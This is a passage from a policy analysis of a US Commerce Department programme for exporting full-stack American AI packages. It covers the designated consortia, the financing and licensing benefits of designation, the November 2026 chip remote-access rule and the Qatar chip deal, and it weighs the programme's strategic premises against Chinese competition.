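If Commerce had refused 15 of the 45 proposals it hasn't approved and was still considering the other 30, it would have approved 33 of the 48 it had decided on, or 69 percent. If it had refused all 45, the approval rate would be 42 percent. The share of the original applications that eventually succeed could be between 42 and 100 percent, provided Commerce doesn't withdraw any designations.

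Resubmission complicates the count further, because a consortium that Commerce refused in November could replace a supplier and succeed the following spring. It would then count as a refusal in the first round but a success overall. Commerce also labels the April to June window "Round 1" on its website, which suggests that it may invite new pre-set consortia later. Anyone comparing the rounds would need to know whether Commerce counts a revised proposal as a new application.

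Even a complete approval rate would be weak evidence of how strict the Secretary was, because a high rate could mean either that he approved weak proposals or that applicants had followed the rules carefully. The program has no cap on approvals, so he never had to turn down a good proposal to make room for a better one.

### Who leads the packages

IANS counted 19 anchor members for the 33 packages in *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The chip designer AMD leads 11 of the packages, a third of the total. The other 18 anchors lead the remaining 22, so at least 14 of them lead exactly one.

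The call does not bar a company from leading several packages. Doing so may suit a chip designer, because the same accelerator can run a hospital's fracture detector in one country and a bank's fraud detector in another, with different partners for each.

Without the number of applications from each anchor, the 11 packages don't show whether Commerce preferred AMD. If AMD submitted only those 11, all of them succeeded, compared with 22 of the other 67 applications, or 33 percent. If it submitted 25, its success rate so far would be 44 percent, compared with 42 percent for everyone else.

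The anchors come from every part of the stack. AMD and Nvidia design chips, and OpenAI develops models. IANS also named Microsoft, IBM, the data company Snowflake and the security company Palo Alto Networks. The inclusion of Palo Alto Networks is evidence that an anchor doesn't need to supply the most valuable part of the offer, because security is likely to be one of the cheaper layers in many packages.

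But all of these are large companies, so we can learn little from them about how small firms fared. Armada is younger and less well known, but it also leads a consortium. A better test would be how many small specialists are ordinary members, and what share of the revenue they can expect.

### Salesforce's package

Salesforce, which sells software that companies use to manage sales and customer service, built its package mostly from products it already has. Stan describes these parts:

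- **Infrastructure:** Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, which runs on American infrastructure.
- **Data:** Informatica, a data-management business that Salesforce bought in 2025.
- **Models:** Salesforce's own xGen models and models from other companies.
- **Applications:** AI agents that run on its Agentforce platform.

Stan didn't identify a separate security product, although every package needs one. Salesforce may have relied on security features built into its platforms. Commerce has promised to interpret the layers broadly, so it would probably accept that, as long as the features protect the AI models and systems themselves.

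Commerce also has to judge the US content of the hardware layer, which is harder because Salesforce can offer cloud services without making any servers. The Secretary's approval doesn't show how officials counted it. They may have measured the equipment behind the cloud service or the value of the service contract, or they may have approved the package without relying on the 51 percent presumption.

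Models from other companies also need to be checked, because Commerce applied its ownership rule to any company that owns a model's intellectual property. If Agentforce customers can normally choose among many models, Salesforce may have to offer fewer in the export package. It would have to exclude Chinese open-weight models and most proprietary models from allied countries.

Salesforce probably passed the experience test for anchors easily. It has said that its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries and in all 15 US Cabinet departments. Kendall Collins, who runs Missionforce, its government cloud business, leads the bid. That choice suggests Salesforce hopes to sell to foreign governments, perhaps more than to private companies.

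### One member, or more than fifty companies

OpenAI's consortium has only one member, so a company can evidently be a consortium by itself. The call had left this slightly unclear.

If Commerce applied the membership rule as written, OpenAI must be the largest provider by value in all five layers, including hardware and infrastructure, although it mainly develops models. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI sells computing power as part of its own service and counts the full price, even if other companies make the chips and run the data centers. Officials may also have interpreted the rule loosely.

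Either way, the decision favors large companies that would rather not share control, because they can hire specialists as subcontractors and keep them out of the consortium. It is less encouraging for small labeling or security firms that hoped the five-layer requirement would force a large company to take them on as partners.

A package with a single member can still have several suppliers, and the rules on Chinese companies and hardware still apply to those behind OpenAI's offer. A foreign buyer worried about where its data will be stored, or who could interrupt its service, would need to look beyond the membership list.

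Nvidia's package is at the other extreme, with more than 50 companies. At most five could have been required to join as the largest providers in their layers, so the rest joined by choice. A group this large probably works more like a catalog than a team. A hospital wouldn't buy from 50 companies at once, but it might choose one of several server makers and one of several applications that run on Nvidia's chips.

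That flexibility appeals to customers, but it makes the package harder to judge. Officials can estimate the US content of a typical order, yet two customers could choose such different servers that one order passed the 51 percent test and the other failed. The main provider in a layer could also change from sale to sale. Commerce left both problems open in the call, and they matter more for a package with dozens of possible combinations.

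Anchors didn't have to submit written proof of their members' consent, so a company's name in a package is weaker evidence than a signed supply contract. This matters for the package that pairs AMD with OpenAI, because OpenAI also has its own package and may prefer to sell through that. A buyer would want to know what OpenAI had agreed to provide, and whether it would offer the same models at the same price in both packages.

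The Wall Street Journal expected the administration to name Anthropic, among other companies, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026). The reports by IANS and Stan on the selections don't connect Anthropic to a particular package. Anthropic could benefit without being an anchor. It could be an ordinary member, or a cloud company could include Claude models in a larger service and count their value as part of its own contract.

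### Cohere, NTT and HUMAIN

The first round also involves some foreign companies, including the Canadian model developer Cohere, the Japanese telecommunications group NTT and HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Their involvement doesn't necessarily mean that Commerce has used its exception for National Champion Enterprises, which lets a foreign company supply the model or the largest share of the hardware in its home country. Neither IANS nor Stan reported that Commerce had named a National Champion Enterprise.

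Cohere is the most likely of the three to need the exception, because the ownership rule for models is strict. If Cohere supplied a proprietary model and Americans owned less than 51 percent of the company, Commerce could approve the package only for Canada. Cohere would not need the exception if it supplied an application, or if a qualifying American company deployed and supported one of its open-weight models.

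NTT has more freedom because it could provide networks, data services or technical support in many countries as an ordinary member. Commerce would have to treat it as a national champion only if it became the largest hardware and infrastructure supplier. In that case, the package could be offered only in Japan.

HUMAIN's status depends partly on whether it is buying or selling. If it bought American servers for its own data center, it would be the customer, and the rules on members wouldn't apply to it. If it helped an American company install a system for a Saudi ministry, it could be a local implementation partner. But if it owned the data center and sold the ministry computing power, it could be the largest provider in the hardware layer. Commerce would then have to approve it as a national champion, even if all the data center's chips came from American companies.

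## What a designated package receives and what it is not promised

In the call, the International Trade Administration listed four benefits that may follow designation:

1. Priority engagement with foreign governments, including introductions and support for "appropriate advocacy" on particular deals.
2. Opportunities to appear at the program's events and in its other activities.
3. Priority consideration for help with export controls on a particular deal, including prioritized review of license applications.
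4. Priority in referring requests for federal financing and in coordinating the agencies involved.

A package will receive "one or more" of these, when officials decide that it is in the US interest. A consortium could therefore get an invitation to a trade event and nothing else. The agency also named five things that designation does not do:

- guarantee an export license or other authorization
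- guarantee financing, insurance, technical assistance or any other federal support
- guarantee that the government will advocate for the consortium in any specific way
- guarantee that a foreign buyer will choose the consortium
- stop Commerce from supporting another designated consortium, or an American company outside the program

Commerce states in the call that it has no obligation to provide "any specific form of support". It set no expiry date for a designation and did not explain how it might withdraw one. Shorter, less authoritative descriptions make the benefits sound firmer. According to the program's website, designated consortia "receive" prioritized license processing and government advocacy, and Stan reported in November that chosen packages get faster export control reviews.

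### Introductions, advocacy and events

Suppose the anchor of the hypothetical X-ray package hopes to sell it to Malaysia's health ministry. A trade officer at the American embassy can find out who is in charge of the purchase, arrange a meeting and attend it. The ambassador can write to the minister to say that the U.S. government would welcome the sale. If the ministry's rules seem to favor a Chinese supplier, American diplomats can object.

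Federal ethics rules normally bar government employees from endorsing a company's products, but they make an exception for agencies with legal authority to promote them. That exception lets trade officers recommend a package. The ministry still chooses under Malaysian procurement law, and American law bars the companies from bribing the ministry's officials.

The anchor can't expect to be the only American company getting this help. If Commerce has designated two X-ray packages, the embassy could introduce both. Through the Advocacy Center, it could also help a company that never applied.

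According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026), companies won more than $383 billion in deals with the center's support between January 20, 2025, and October 2026. The department put the total for the same part of the Biden administration at $73.4 billion. These figures show that official backing often accompanies very large contracts, but none of the money can be credited to designated packages, because Commerce announced the first of them in November.

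The second benefit, a place at events, might mean a stand at a trade fair or a demonstration for a visiting delegation. Commerce didn't name any events in the call or say who would pay for travel. Trump's order provided no new funds, and federal law forbids agencies to spend more than Congress has appropriated, so the number of events depends on existing budgets. The benefit is probably worth more to a young company like Armada than to Microsoft, which can get meetings with most health ministers without Commerce's help.

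### Referrals for financing

A financing referral is an introduction to a government lender. Three agencies matter most:

| Agency | Main role | What it could do for a hospital package |
|---|---|---|
| Export-Import Bank (EXIM) | Finances purchases of American exports | Lend a foreign hospital network the money for servers, or guarantee a commercial bank's loan |
| International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) | Finances projects abroad, mainly in developing countries | Lend to the company that builds the data center, buy a stake in it, or insure it against political risks such as expropriation |
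| Trade and Development Agency (USTDA) | Helps prepare projects | Pay for a study of whether the hospitals have enough electricity and network capacity |

A guide by the Climate Leadership Council (2025), an American policy group, describes much the same division of work, in which EXIM handles export finance, DFC handles project finance and USTDA handles project preparation. A large deal could use all three.

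Commerce cannot order the financing agencies to fund a package. The call makes referrals subject to each agency's legal authority and underwriting standards, the tests a lender applies before taking on a risk. DFC's main purpose is development, so it might turn down a profitable hospital project in France. EXIM must have a reasonable assurance of repayment, so it could reject a heavily indebted hospital network even if the Secretary of Commerce thought the package excellent.

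*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), published by the legal commentary site Just Security, proposes a different order of events. Commerce and USTDA would first help a foreign partner turn its needs into a written request. American companies would respond, the partner would pick one, and the three agencies would then offer the winner loan guarantees or political risk insurance. Under this plan, a lender would at least know the buyer and the price, whereas a pre-set package may have neither when Commerce designates it.

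EXIM has done more than the call requires. EXIM (2026) launched its ExportAI Initiative on May 21, while companies were still preparing proposals, and has since renamed it ExportSI. The bank offers insurance and loan guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and guarantees for long-term ones. It promises faster processing for approved technologies.

EXIM also applies more flexible US-content rules to qualifying exports that Commerce has designated. This could be the most concrete advantage of designation, though it is not among the four benefits in the call. For the hypothetical hardware with 47 percent US content, designation might now make a loan easier to get than under the bank's usual conditions for deals below 51 percent, but EXIM's description of the initiative does not include a new minimum percentage.

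In EXIM's own example, counting certain foreign content adds more than $80 million of support, or roughly a third, which implies an increase from about $240 million under the ordinary approach to $320 million under the new one. EXIM has also replaced detailed certification of content with a simplified statement by the exporter. This will save a server maker a good deal of work, since one machine contains parts from many countries, but it gives the bank less information to catch exaggerated claims.

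### Whether any money has been set aside

No agency appears to have set aside money for the program. In May, EXIM mentioned "potentially billions in financing", an estimate of what it might lend. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reported that the administration had not disclosed an allocation for AI exports or the interest rates and repayment periods EXIM would offer.

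According to the same article, which used figures from the Institute for Progress, EXIM's legal lending limit was $135 billion, of which about $34.1 billion was in use. All the bank's customers, including those that sell aircraft or power stations, share the unused lending room of about $101 billion, and each loan still has to pass its own review. The bank was also due for renewal by Congress in 2026, so its future lending depends partly on legislators.

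The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) already has a mandate to increase its financing for AI and other "transformational" exports, so an AI exporter may not need designation to interest the bank. Designation may still get the application to the right person sooner and allow more foreign content.

### A faster license or an easier one

The third benefit is priority for export license applications, which Commerce promised only "as permitted by law and agency procedure". The Bureau of Industry and Security issues these licenses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. An official can review an application ahead of others, tell the applicant early that a document is missing, or press another department for its opinion, but the application must still pass the same test.

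Suppose a license decision normally takes 120 days and a designated consortium gets one in 60. If the buyer has links to the Chinese military, the consortium should still expect a refusal, but two months sooner.

Commerce did not offer designated packages a more lenient license review, in which applications face an easier test for approval. It made such a change in January 2026 for certain chip exports to China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, which improved an exporter's chances even if the wait stayed the same.

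In practice, priority review can still make approval more likely. An official with half the usual time may miss a shell company among the buyers, and one who knows that the Secretary personally chose a package may hesitate to refuse it. Unless the bureau hires more staff, giving one application priority also delays other exporters' applications.

Some of the time saved could be harmless, because officials can use the proposal to study a server's specifications before there is a customer. But with AI chips the customer is often the main worry, and officials can't check a customer who hasn't been identified yet.

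### The chip rule of November 16

On the day Commerce named the first 33 packages, its Bureau of Industry and Security released a 132-page rule on advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives November 19 as the effective date and January 19, 2027, as the comment deadline.

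Its first main part deals with rented computing power. A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips without a license could still rent them in another country's data center. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the bureau concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, a view it repeated in 2014.

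The bureau has now narrowed the gap by controlling the chips that go into such data centers. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center, wherever it is, will provide "significant" computing power to a company based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of these places.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Operators have to add up the computing power of data centers that work together as one system.

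The control also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive, and the owner or operator then needs the license. A center that was already serving them has 90 days to get one if it wants to continue. The bureau exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, and will judge other applications case by case.

The second main part requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning the chips might end up with someone else. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Chips for companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, and so are chips for companies with an American ultimate parent.

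The bureau also tightened checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in certain countries. It formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that the government never enforced. Countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule could face import restrictions or stricter chip licensing.

### A designated package for Malaysia

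Suppose Commerce has designated the hypothetical X-ray package, and a Malaysian hospital network wants to buy it. The package contains accelerators powerful enough to fall under the new rule. Whether the consortium needs a license to send them to Malaysia depends on who will receive them:

| Recipient of the chips | License needed because they are going to Malaysia? |
|---|---|
| The Virginia cloud company, for its own data center in Malaysia | No, if the exporter reports the shipment as required |
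| The cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary | No, on the same condition |
| The hospital network | Yes |
| A Malaysian telecom operator that hosts the system | Yes |
| A Japanese cloud company's data center in Malaysia | Yes |

The seller's nationality makes no difference. An American anchor that sells servers to the hospitals needs a license, even though the government has recommended its package. If the cloud company instead keeps the servers and rents computing power to the hospitals, the exemption should apply.

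Accounts differ on who has to report. Stan (2026) wrote in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exempt companies file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster assigns the duty to the company that exports or transfers the chips. These may be the same company if the cloud provider ships its own equipment. A server maker that ships directly to Malaysia would be safer assuming that it has to report.

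A mixed arrangement, such as a Malaysian telecom operator buying the servers and leasing all of them to the American cloud company, is harder to classify. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", so an American user might be enough even though the operator takes delivery. But the operator would own the servers and could later lease them to someone else. A careful exporter would ask the bureau for guidance or apply for a license.

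The cloud company then has to check its other customers. Suppose it rents spare capacity in Malaysia, equivalent to 500 H100s, to a company from Shenzhen. That is 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. At 1,000 H100s the total is 15.8 million, and the cloud company would need a license. It could also exceed the threshold by renting the Shenzhen company 500 in Malaysia and 500 in Thailand, if the two data centers operate as one. The exemption for American companies applies to the five-country requirement and does not appear to lift the control on remote access.

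If the cloud company later sold the servers to a Malaysian bank, it would need a license, because the rule covers transfers within Malaysia as well as shipments to it.

The rest of the package is easier to export. The generators and the doctors' application are not advanced chips, though the consortium would still have to check them against other export rules. The model would probably need no license under the chip controls, since the bureau has removed the Diffusion Rule's special category for model weights. If the hospitals only use the software on a server in the United States and can't download it, no export has occurred under the bureau's traditional interpretation, as Wiley describes it.

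Priority licensing is therefore worth most to the consortium if it sells the hardware to the hospitals. If the American cloud company owns the chips, there may be no license application to speed up. The exemption favors American-run cloud services over Malaysian-owned equipment, which is in tension with the program's aim of winning over governments worried about depending on American companies. A consortium that named Malaysia as its target in June wrote its proposal before the country requirement existed, and may now want to change who owns the data center.

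### Whether promotion weakens control

A department that has recommended a package to a foreign minister will be embarrassed if it then refuses the license. Critics can reasonably worry that officials will approve a doubtful sale to avoid that embarrassment, or won't look closely at a buyer the ambassador has already met. The risk should be greatest for packages whose chips go to foreign owners in countries with a history of smuggling.

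The autumn's scandal at Nvidia has increased concern about smuggling. Stan reported that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive the week before the rule appeared, after he admitted an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cited reports, so far unproven, that she had helped arrange $12 billion in deals between the two companies and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

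The affair is weak evidence against the program, because none of these reports connects Megaspeed's purchases to the program. At most, the affair suggests that a large sale to a company in Southeast Asia can go wrong in ways that are hard for U.S. officials to detect, and the program is meant to produce more large sales abroad.

The link to the chip rule is stronger but also limited. Johnson described Commerce as rushing to put the rule in place, which fits Dille's account of it as a response to the scandal. But Wiley called it "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster said that companies had generally expected some of the changes. The scandal may well have affected the timing, but it is unlikely to be why officials began writing a 132-page rule.

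The government's reply is that promotion and control serve the same policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the United States wants the world to adopt its technology "for legitimate commercial purposes" while it keeps sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. The call is consistent with this, since designation does not guarantee a license. On November 16, the day it presented its packages, Commerce also restricted chip sales to five promising markets, which it would hardly have done if promotion had taken over the department.

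But the bureau also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The bureau didn't say why it hadn't written this one. The White House may not have trusted Commerce to write a strict enough rule, which would make the day's events less reassuring about the department itself. There could be other reasons, including the Treasury's experience with financial sanctions.

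In June, Just Security called the program's strategic logic sound and proposed that the government support a deal only if the companies verified their customers, met cybersecurity requirements and took measures against chip smuggling. Commerce asked applicants to describe their compliance programs but set no minimum standard for checking customers. Such a standard would require little extra of careful companies and give trade officers a better answer when colleagues ask whether a buyer is safe.

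### The chip deal with Qatar

A week after it named the packages, Commerce made a much firmer promise to Qatar's government. The department will authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, under the agreement in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), dated November 23. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate there. Commerce valued the exports at tens of billions of dollars.

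The deal does not appear to have run through the program. The announcement doesn't mention the program, a consortium or a designated package, and the deal covers only chips, not a full stack. Commerce compared it with earlier deals in the Gulf and presented it as a follow-up to an economic partnership that Trump agreed with Qatar in May 2025, two months before he ordered the program.

Unlike designation, the Qatar agreement gives a company that sells AI hardware a buyer, a destination, a maximum quantity and a commitment to authorize the exports. Its security terms are also more definite. They cover physical and remote access to the chips and require checks on customers' identities, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

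The program and the deal could still overlap if an American company that operates data centers in Qatar also led a designated package. The company could then use the authorized chips to run the package's models and applications for Qatari customers. Commerce did not say which companies would supply the chips or operate the centers, or whether members of designated consortia would have any priority. A consortium that wanted to equip a data center in Qatar would still need a share of the 300,000 chips or a separate license.

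## Does the case for promoting American AI abroad hold?

Trump and his officials have defended the program in orders, press releases and testimony, but never as a single argument. Their reasons amount to four premises:

1. Countries that adopt one supplier's AI tend to stay with it.
2. Without American action, Chinese suppliers will take many of these markets.
3. Foreign buyers want complete packages.
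4. Government backing wins sales that American companies would not win alone.

If the first premise is false, an early sale brings little lasting influence. If the fourth is false, American companies might still win these markets, but Commerce's help would make no difference.

### The administration's case

The case for promoting American AI abroad usually starts with telecommunications. Huawei became the world's largest supplier of telecom equipment partly through small early sales in countries that others overlooked, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. Governments that later wanted to remove the equipment, including the US government, found it slow and expensive to replace. Officials fear the same will happen with AI. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on 3,000 Huawei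 chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "the full Chinese stack is here," Taipei Times (2025) reported. The minister's office soon retracted the announcement.

The think tank CNAS argues on security grounds in *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) that Beijing could use a Chinese supplier to spy on a country or pressure it. CNAS also makes a commercial argument that Google and Microsoft earn roughly half their revenue abroad and American start-ups need foreign markets to grow.

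The government also has a reasonable economic case for stepping in. A cloud company deciding whether to bid in Honduras considers its own likely profit but not the benefit to the United States of keeping Huawei out of Honduran government data centers, so it may skip a market that Washington cares about. Chinese competitors can rely on state support in the same market. Commerce official David Fogel told Congress in July that "this is a race America has to win." Because Trump gave the program no new money, a fairly small number of extra sales could justify the effort.

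### How hard it is to change suppliers

Models seem to be the easiest layer to replace. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models in *The ATOM Report* (2026), partly with data from OpenRouter. In January 2025, Meta's models handled 37.4 percent of the text processed by the ten most popular open models on OpenRouter. A year later their share was zero, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Xiaomi together had 58 percent. Some customers may still have been using Meta's models, because the data cover only each month's top ten.

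Users of chatbot websites have switched services almost as readily. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the research organization RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) compared visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese services. The Chinese share of visits rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By August it had fallen by roughly half, leaving the American services with about 93 percent.

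OpenRouter's customers picked a service that makes switching easy, and most chatbot users have nothing to move when they switch. A tax office that has tested a model, trained its staff and connected the model to its records would switch more slowly. Lambert and Brand's figures on customized models give this some support. Even with few new releases from Meta, its Llama family still accounted for about 10 percent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website.

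Chips are harder to replace. Nvidia's customers also have to use Nvidia's software, according to a Just Security article on technology cooperation with India. A buyer that moves to Huawei chips must therefore adapt its programs as well as pay for new machines. Cloud services are somewhere in between. France put its government Health Data Hub on Microsoft's Azure cloud, then switched to a domestic supplier after years of controversy over possible American access to the data. This is only one case, but it shows that a determined government can move even sensitive records off an American cloud if it is prepared to spend years doing so.

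A country can stay with a supplier in one layer of the AI stack and still choose different suppliers in the others. Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked operator, uses Huawei technology in its cloud infrastructure and Nvidia chips in its AI computing service. Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American. A hospital could run Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, so selling the servers doesn't secure a market for American models.

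The first premise is therefore fairly strong for data centers and weak for models. Its supporters also use it to back aims that can conflict. CNAS wants the program to help "lock in an enduring advantage" for American and allied exporters, but also wants common technical standards so that buyers don't get stuck with one vendor. These aims are compatible if buyers mostly switch between American companies, but a standard that lets a hospital replace Microsoft with Google may also help it move to a French or Chinese supplier.

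### Chinese models abroad

Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly. Lambert and Brand found that users had downloaded them 1.15 billion times by March 2026, compared with 723 million times for American ones. A year earlier, American models led by 177 million downloads to 97 million. In January 2026, Chinese models also handled 72.7 percent of the text processed by OpenRouter's leading open models.

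Downloads are a poor measure of use, as Lambert and Brand acknowledge. Automated tests can download the same small model thousands of times, while a bank can download a large one once and run it for years. Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, and much of its lead comes from small models. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41 percent, apparently using a broader count that includes models made by individuals.

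Visits to chatbot websites give nearly the opposite result, with American services far ahead in 2025. Conversable Economist's *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) notes that those figures leave out anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately. Both results can be correct, since the public mostly visits American chatbots while developers who want open weights mostly choose Chinese models.

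Some of the highest Chinese shares are in places where the program could never have led to a sale. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and about 43 percent in Russia, according to Microsoft figures reported in EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*. The 11 countries where Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese services had reached 20 percent are more relevant, though some of them also have close ties to Beijing.

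Governments have also begun to build on Chinese models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), an opinion article on the legal website Lawfare, reports that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both use Qwen. Both countries are rich and have good access to American companies, so their use of Qwen is better evidence for the second premise than hundreds of millions of anonymous downloads.

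American open models can still compete. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times as many downloads as Lambert and Brand's benchmark for models of that size.

### Chinese chips abroad

The Next Web reported that, as of late August 2026, nobody had confirmed a completed foreign sale of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, although the company had been trying to sell them abroad for more than a year.

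Huawei's most detailed known offer was to the Egyptian government. The company proposed 2,008 Ascend chips, 1,408 for training models and 600 for running them, and said it could finish the job in 12 months. Together, the chips would do roughly the work of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. The American approval for Qatar, by comparison, covers up to 300,000 chips.

Malaysia could be a more important customer. In September, its government had not decided but was leaning toward Huawei's Ascend 910C for a $494 million project to keep national data under Malaysian control, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Bloomberg said that choosing Huawei might make Malaysia the first government known to have officially picked Chinese AI chips over American ones. In Latin America, Huawei was only considering whether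 to offer Ascend chips, its regional cloud chief told Patrick (2026) in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

Analysts disagree about how long Huawei will stay behind. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire compared performance and production estimates and concluded that Huawei "is not a rising competitor." The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) described newer designs and in-house memory that could narrow the gap, as well as the Ascend 960 chip, which should go on sale in 2027. Huawei's history in telecommunications is a reason to take even small first orders seriously, since one working data center in Cairo would help it sell another.

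American policy on chip sales to China could also affect the outcome. CNAS warned in 2025 that large sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China would make it easier for Chinese companies to export their own chips, because China would need fewer of those chips at home. From December 2025 through May 2026, Commerce approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list them as "Approved, not shipped." Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged its own AI companies from buying the H200. If those companies keep buying from Huawei instead, Huawei will have fewer chips to sell abroad.

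So the second premise is largely true of open-weight models, but for chips it is still mostly a forecast. The program, however, can do most for expensive hardware, where American companies already lead. An embassy can help a server maker win a tender, but it can't do much about a developer in Nairobi who downloads Qwen for free. The ban on Chinese models keeps Qwen out of American packages but doesn't give that developer a better alternative. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, recommend more direct measures: stronger support for American open models, incentives to release them under permissive licenses, and adjusted export controls.

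### Complete packages or separate parts

Chinese companies evidently think complete packages sell. Alibaba and Huawei market "AI in a box" bundles of chips, cloud services and trained models to buyers with less technical experience, according to CNAS. Huawei's bid in Egypt with iFlytek, a Chinese speech and surveillance company, included software to identify people and vehicles using a national population database. A ministry with few engineers may well prefer one supplier that takes responsibility for everything.

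But these examples show what sellers offer, and recent evidence on what governments buy is different. Qatar's agreement with Commerce covers only chips. Malaysia chose Telekom Malaysia as operator through a public tender, considered chips separately, and encouraged local telecom companies to propose broader AI systems with foreign partners. Indian companies are developing specialized models that can run on several kinds of chip. All three countries have capable technology companies or plenty of money, so smaller and poorer buyers may be more interested in a package.

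Local control often matters more to these governments than getting a complete package. Malaysia wants government, military and intelligence data to stay in the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has objected to the US Cloud Act, under which American courts can order American technology companies to hand over data they store abroad. If an American cloud company ran the package, it could receive such an order however good the package's five layers were.

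Price matters too. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) cites Huawei's steep discounts during a global memory shortage. Bloomberg put more weight on control of data, and the two motives could easily reinforce each other. Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models cost one-sixth to one-fourth as much as American ones, although most individual users don't notice the difference because they use free versions.

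Commerce can reply that customers don't have to buy a whole package. They may take single layers from the menu, and the on-demand route now lets companies respond to one buyer's needs. These points defend the program as a whole well, but they are less convincing as a defense of the pre-set route, which makes companies assemble all five layers before they know whether anyone wants them.

### What counts as an additional sale

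The fourth premise is about additionality, the extent to which a program causes sales that would not have happened without it. Nobody can watch the same deal unfold both with and without official help, but the idea is easy to express in terms of probability:

expected additional sales = value of the deal × (chance of winning with the program − chance without it)

Suppose Commerce designates packages from two companies. One is about to sell a $900 million data center to a longtime customer in an allied country. The other hopes to sell the $100 million X-ray system in a country where Huawei is the favorite. The figures are invented.

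| | Data center for an ally | X-ray system in a contested market |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $900 million | $100 million |
| Chance without the program | 95% | 20% |
| Chance with the program | 97% | 60% |
| Expected additional sales | $18 million | $40 million |

If both deals close, officials could announce $1 billion in exports, although the program's expected contribution was $58 million. The smaller deal accounts for more than two-thirds of that $58 million, but an official judged by total sales would still spend her time on the data center.

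The result also depends on what "without the program" means. Commerce's trade officers and the Advocacy Center helped exporters before 2025 and still do. If ordinary embassy support would have raised the X-ray system's chance from 20 to 50 percent, designation adds only the last 10 points, or $10 million. The other $30 million comes from help the government could have provided without this program.

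Limited chip supply also complicates the case. CNAS researchers described chip production in 2026 as a binding constraint on building AI computing capacity. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a sale to Egypt may mean fewer chips for a customer in Texas or Japan. Total American sales would then barely change, and the program's benefit would have to come from where the chips went.

### What the official totals measure

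*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, IANS's report on the July hearing, cites very large figures from officials. Commerce counted $428 billion in client-verified deals during 2025. Caleb Orr, an assistant secretary of state, said his department had contributed to more than $515 billion in commercial gains since January 20, 2025, and that these gains supported an estimated 1.4 million jobs.

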